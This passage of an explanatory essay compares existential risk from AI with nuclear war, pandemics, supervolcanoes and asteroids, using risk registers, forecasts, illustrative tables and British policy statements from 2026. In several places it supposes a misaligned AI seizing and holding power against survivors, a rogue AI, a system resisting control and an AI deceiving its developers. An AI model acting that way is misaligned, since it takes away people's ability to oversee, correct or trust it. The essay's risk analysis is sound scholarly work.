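AI usually comes lower on official lists because governments design them to prepare for emergencies in the next few years. Britain's 2023 National Risk Register assessed 89 risks, mostly by estimating the likelihood of a reasonable worst case within five years, or two years for deliberate attacks. It gave a pandemic a 5–25% chance and the highest impact rating. It classed AI as a chronic risk, one that builds up over time, and so did not score it alongside pandemics and blackouts. A gradual loss of control over several decades would be hard to fit into such a register.

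Rankings in business surveys also depend on the period covered. In the World Economic Forum's 2025 survey of about 900 experts, harm from AI ranked near the bottom of the list for the next two years but sixth for the next ten. Extreme weather ranked first over ten years. The Forum asks about damage to a significant share of the world's economy, population or natural resources, which is a much lower threshold than permanent loss.

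The United Nations and the International Science Council, a body that represents scientific organisations, have described 302 hazards to help governments reduce the risk of disasters. The council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023) identifies ten of them that could grow into a global catastrophe. It lists AI and climate change separately because they can create or worsen other hazards, so AI's absence from the ten does not mean that the experts dismissed it.

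*Four new horsemen of an apocalypse* compares AI with pandemics, supervolcanoes and solar flares and judges that AI probably poses the greatest risk. It omits nuclear war and climate change, so it cannot show that AI ranks first overall. In the March 2026 Metaculus forecast, which covered every cause, AI accounted for more of the extinction risk than all other causes combined.

### How the choice of outcome changes the order

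An example with invented numbers shows how one set of beliefs can produce three different rankings. Suppose somebody gives these probabilities for three outcomes that do not overlap over the next century.

| Danger | More than 10% of people die, but the survivors recover | Extinction | Permanent disempowerment, with most people alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 0.6% | 0% |
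| AI | 1% | 0.4% | 3% |

Nuclear war ranks first by the chance of mass death (the sum of the first two columns) at 4.1%, followed by pandemics at 2.6% and AI at 1.4%. If only extinction counts, as in the American law, pandemics come first and AI second. If every existential catastrophe counts, as in the last two columns, AI comes first at 3.4%, compared with 0.6% for pandemics and 0.2% for nuclear war.

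AI ranks first only because of the 3% figure for disempowerment, which is also the hardest to estimate. AI would lose its lead if that figure were below 0.2%. The lead could also shrink if a comfortable future without power were less bad than extinction. Someone who considered disempowerment a tenth as bad as extinction would count the 3% as 0.3%, which would leave AI at 0.7%, just ahead of pandemics at 0.6%.

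People who agree about how likely each disaster is can still disagree about which matters most. An emergency planner has good reason to care mainly about deaths, while a philosopher who cares about the whole future of humanity will give far more weight to whether people can recover.

### Recovery and the time left to act

Most dangers other than AI are much more likely to cause mass death than permanent loss. Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war is low because he knew of no scientific account of how a war with present arsenals could kill everyone, and no solid account of how it could permanently end civilisation.

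Larger arsenals could change that. In 1976 the physicist Bernard Feld estimated that a nuclear explosion on the ground, with a megaton of its energy coming from fission, would spread lethal fallout over about 2,500 square kilometres. Willis and colleagues use his estimate to calculate how many would cover all the land on Earth:

150,000,000 / 2,500 = 60,000 explosions

Willis and colleagues think nuclear war is very unlikely to cause human extinction unless somebody builds an arsenal for that purpose. People in good shelters might survive even 60,000 one-megaton explosions. The world once had about 70,000 warheads, but most were much less powerful than a megaton.

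They have only moderate confidence in what is known about recovery from a global catastrophe, and low confidence in what is known about recovery from a collapse of civilisation. A pandemic or a nuclear winter would end, and the survivors could try to rebuild without opposition, but a misaligned AI in secure control might try to stop them. This is a strong reason to rank AI above disasters that would kill more people, provided that AI could hold on to power, which is the most disputed part of the argument.

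The dangers also differ in when they might happen. In the 2022 tournament, experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 1% for nuclear war and 0.35% for AI. For a catastrophe by 2050, they ranked AI higher, at 5% compared with 3.4% for nuclear war. They made these forecasts before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and might well now expect AI to overtake nuclear war sooner.

An early date makes AI more urgent only if people have to act before it. A nuclear war could begin with less than an hour's warning, but the danger continues from year to year, and a government that neglected it for five years could usually still reduce it afterwards. With AI, it might be too late after five years of neglect. The difference in urgency therefore depends mostly on forecasts of how quickly AI will improve.

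### Where effort would do the most good

The largest risk is not always the best one to work on, because some risks are more tractable, meaning that extra effort reduces them more. Suppose that a certain sum could remove either a fiftieth of a 5% risk from AI or a quarter of a 1% risk from pandemics. Spending it on AI would reduce the total risk by 0.1 percentage points, while spending it on pandemics would reduce it by 0.25.

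Engineers have some ability to deflect asteroids. In 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small one and measurably changed its orbit. Willis and colleagues found no credible way to prevent a supervolcano from erupting, though people could store food in case one does. Against pandemics, Ord is most enthusiastic about cleaner indoor air and about sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater samples, which could reveal an outbreak of an unknown disease before anyone fell ill. Both measures would also help with ordinary infections.

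For AI, Willis and colleagues list safer design, human oversight of important decisions, the ability to withdraw a system and a pause in development. They called response and recovery "not applicable" because nobody knew enough about what might happen. RAND has since studied responses to a rogue AI and found that the most drastic ones might harm people more than the AI. Prevention therefore matters more for AI than for a pandemic, where vaccines can save most people after the disease has spread.

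A neglected problem may offer better opportunities because nobody has tried the obvious measures. In 2020 this was a strong reason to work on AI. It is weaker now that governments have AI safety institutes and the largest companies employ their own safety researchers, though spending on these efforts is small compared with what the companies spend on making AI more capable. Nuclear risk has become more neglected. When the MacArthur Foundation stopped funding nuclear work, experts in arms control had to look for other careers just when Ord thought the world needed them most. Someone who ranks AI first could therefore reasonably give the next million dollars to nuclear arms control.

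### How AI affects the other risks

AI could affect most of the other dangers, though a list with one row for each treats them as separate. Willis and colleagues describe several ways AI might make nuclear war more likely without controlling any weapons. A president might receive a false warning of incoming missiles from a faulty system. A government might strike first because it wrongly trusted AI to find all of its enemy's weapons, including those on submarines. Rivals might also lose trust in one another as each used AI to deceive the other's forces.

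AI could similarly help someone start a pandemic. Ord points out that very few people want to, but that the chance of one of them succeeding grows as more people gain the ability. When researchers rewarded a drug-discovery model for toxicity instead of penalising it, the model designed thousands of toxic molecules in a few hours. Those were chemicals, not diseases, and making them would still have taken equipment and practical skill. The same kind of technology can speed up the search for vaccines and treatments, and AI might also help people detect outbreaks or track asteroids.

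The next table uses invented probabilities to show how such effects can make a ranking misleading.

| Cause of an existential catastrophe | Without advanced AI | If AI worsens the other risks | If AI reduces the other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| Nuclear war | 2% | 3% | 1% |
| Total | 4% | 8% | 4% |

For a government deciding whether to restrict AI, the total risk is more useful than the ranking of the three catastrophes. If AI worsens the other two risks, it is responsible for half of the total, even though an AI takeover is the least likely catastrophe. If AI reduces them, a takeover is the most likely, but a world without advanced AI would be no safer.

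Nobody knows which of these columns is closer to the truth. Willis and colleagues thought there was too little evidence to conclude that AI would turn existing dangers into global catastrophes in the period they considered. Other dangers could also increase the risk from AI. A severe pandemic or a regional war could leave governments too weak or too hostile to one another to supervise AI, or to cooperate to deflect an asteroid.

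### Measured frequencies and judgement

Critics object that a ranking such as Ord's compares measurements with guesses. Geologists and astronomers can estimate that an object about three kilometres across hits the Earth roughly once every 10 million years, a chance of 1 in 100,000 per century. No similar rate can be calculated for AI takeovers, because there are no past cases to count. The AI estimate of 1 in 10 is 10,000 times as high, and putting it on the same list makes it look equally well founded.

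Even estimates of existential risk from natural hazards require some judgement. Willis and colleagues report that a supereruption has a chance of about 0.0067% in any year, or roughly 0.67% per century. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from one at 1 in 10,000 per century. Together, these figures imply that only about one supereruption in 67 would cause an existential catastrophe. Rocks can show how often volcanoes erupt, but no measurement can show what share of supereruptions would be that severe. Humans survived the eruption of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, but they did not then depend on global trade or on a few major crops.

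Estimates of the risk of nuclear war depend on judgement almost as much as those for AI. The mathematician Martin Hellman put the chance of a large nuclear war at about 1% a year (range 0.3% to 3%). His central figure implies about a 54% chance by 2100, while other estimates run from almost zero to more than 80%. Governments have never ignored nuclear weapons because of this disagreement. However, they know what the weapons can do from the attacks on two cities and about 2,000 tests, while researchers have no such knowledge about a superintelligent AI.

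Weak evidence is therefore a reason to be very uncertain about where AI ranks, but it does not by itself justify ranking AI last. Willis and colleagues similarly warn that low confidence in an estimate is different from low probability. Weak evidence also affects what governments should do first. They can buy equipment and write detailed plans for a well-understood danger, but for AI it makes sense to spend more on learning how large the danger is and to prefer measures that would be useful even if it turned out to be small.

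### Public statements and the objection about present harm

The best-known public comparison is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, signed by AI researchers and company heads. It places the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war", but gives no numbers and does not rank the three by likelihood. This made it easier for people with very different estimates to sign, but it does not help governments divide a budget among the three risks. The statement mentions only extinction, so it leaves out permanent disempowerment.

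The British government has since emphasized control. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that people must always remain in control of AI, and warned that it was approaching the point where it could improve itself without human direction. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham wants the G20 group of major economies to agree on four protections when Britain chairs it in 2027. First, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Second, developers should tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Fourth, AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

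The AI Security Institute had briefed Burnham beforehand. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda, but he did not claim it was more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A meeting's agenda also depends on what its members might agree on and how urgent the issue seems that year.

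Critics of statements like these also complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Companies may even prefer to discuss extinction, since it sounds less like their own fault and is a more distant threat than a lawsuit.

There is some evidence against the claim that attention to existential risks from AI distracts from its present harms. In three survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi studied more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about existential risks became more worried about them, but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. However, people can worry about both at once, and the finding may not apply to parliaments, where time spent on one bill is unavailable for another.

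The conflict between addressing present harms and existential risk is smaller where the same measure helps with both. Rules that make companies report incidents would help people who lose money or jobs because of a faulty AI, and might also provide early warning of a system that resisted control. When Burnham called for human control, he also ordered a review of cyber defences across the British government, after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that AI tools had probably made possible. But research on whether a superintelligent AI would deceive its developers does little for someone whom an algorithm has wrongly denied a benefit, so a government that funds work on both problems still has to decide how much each should get.
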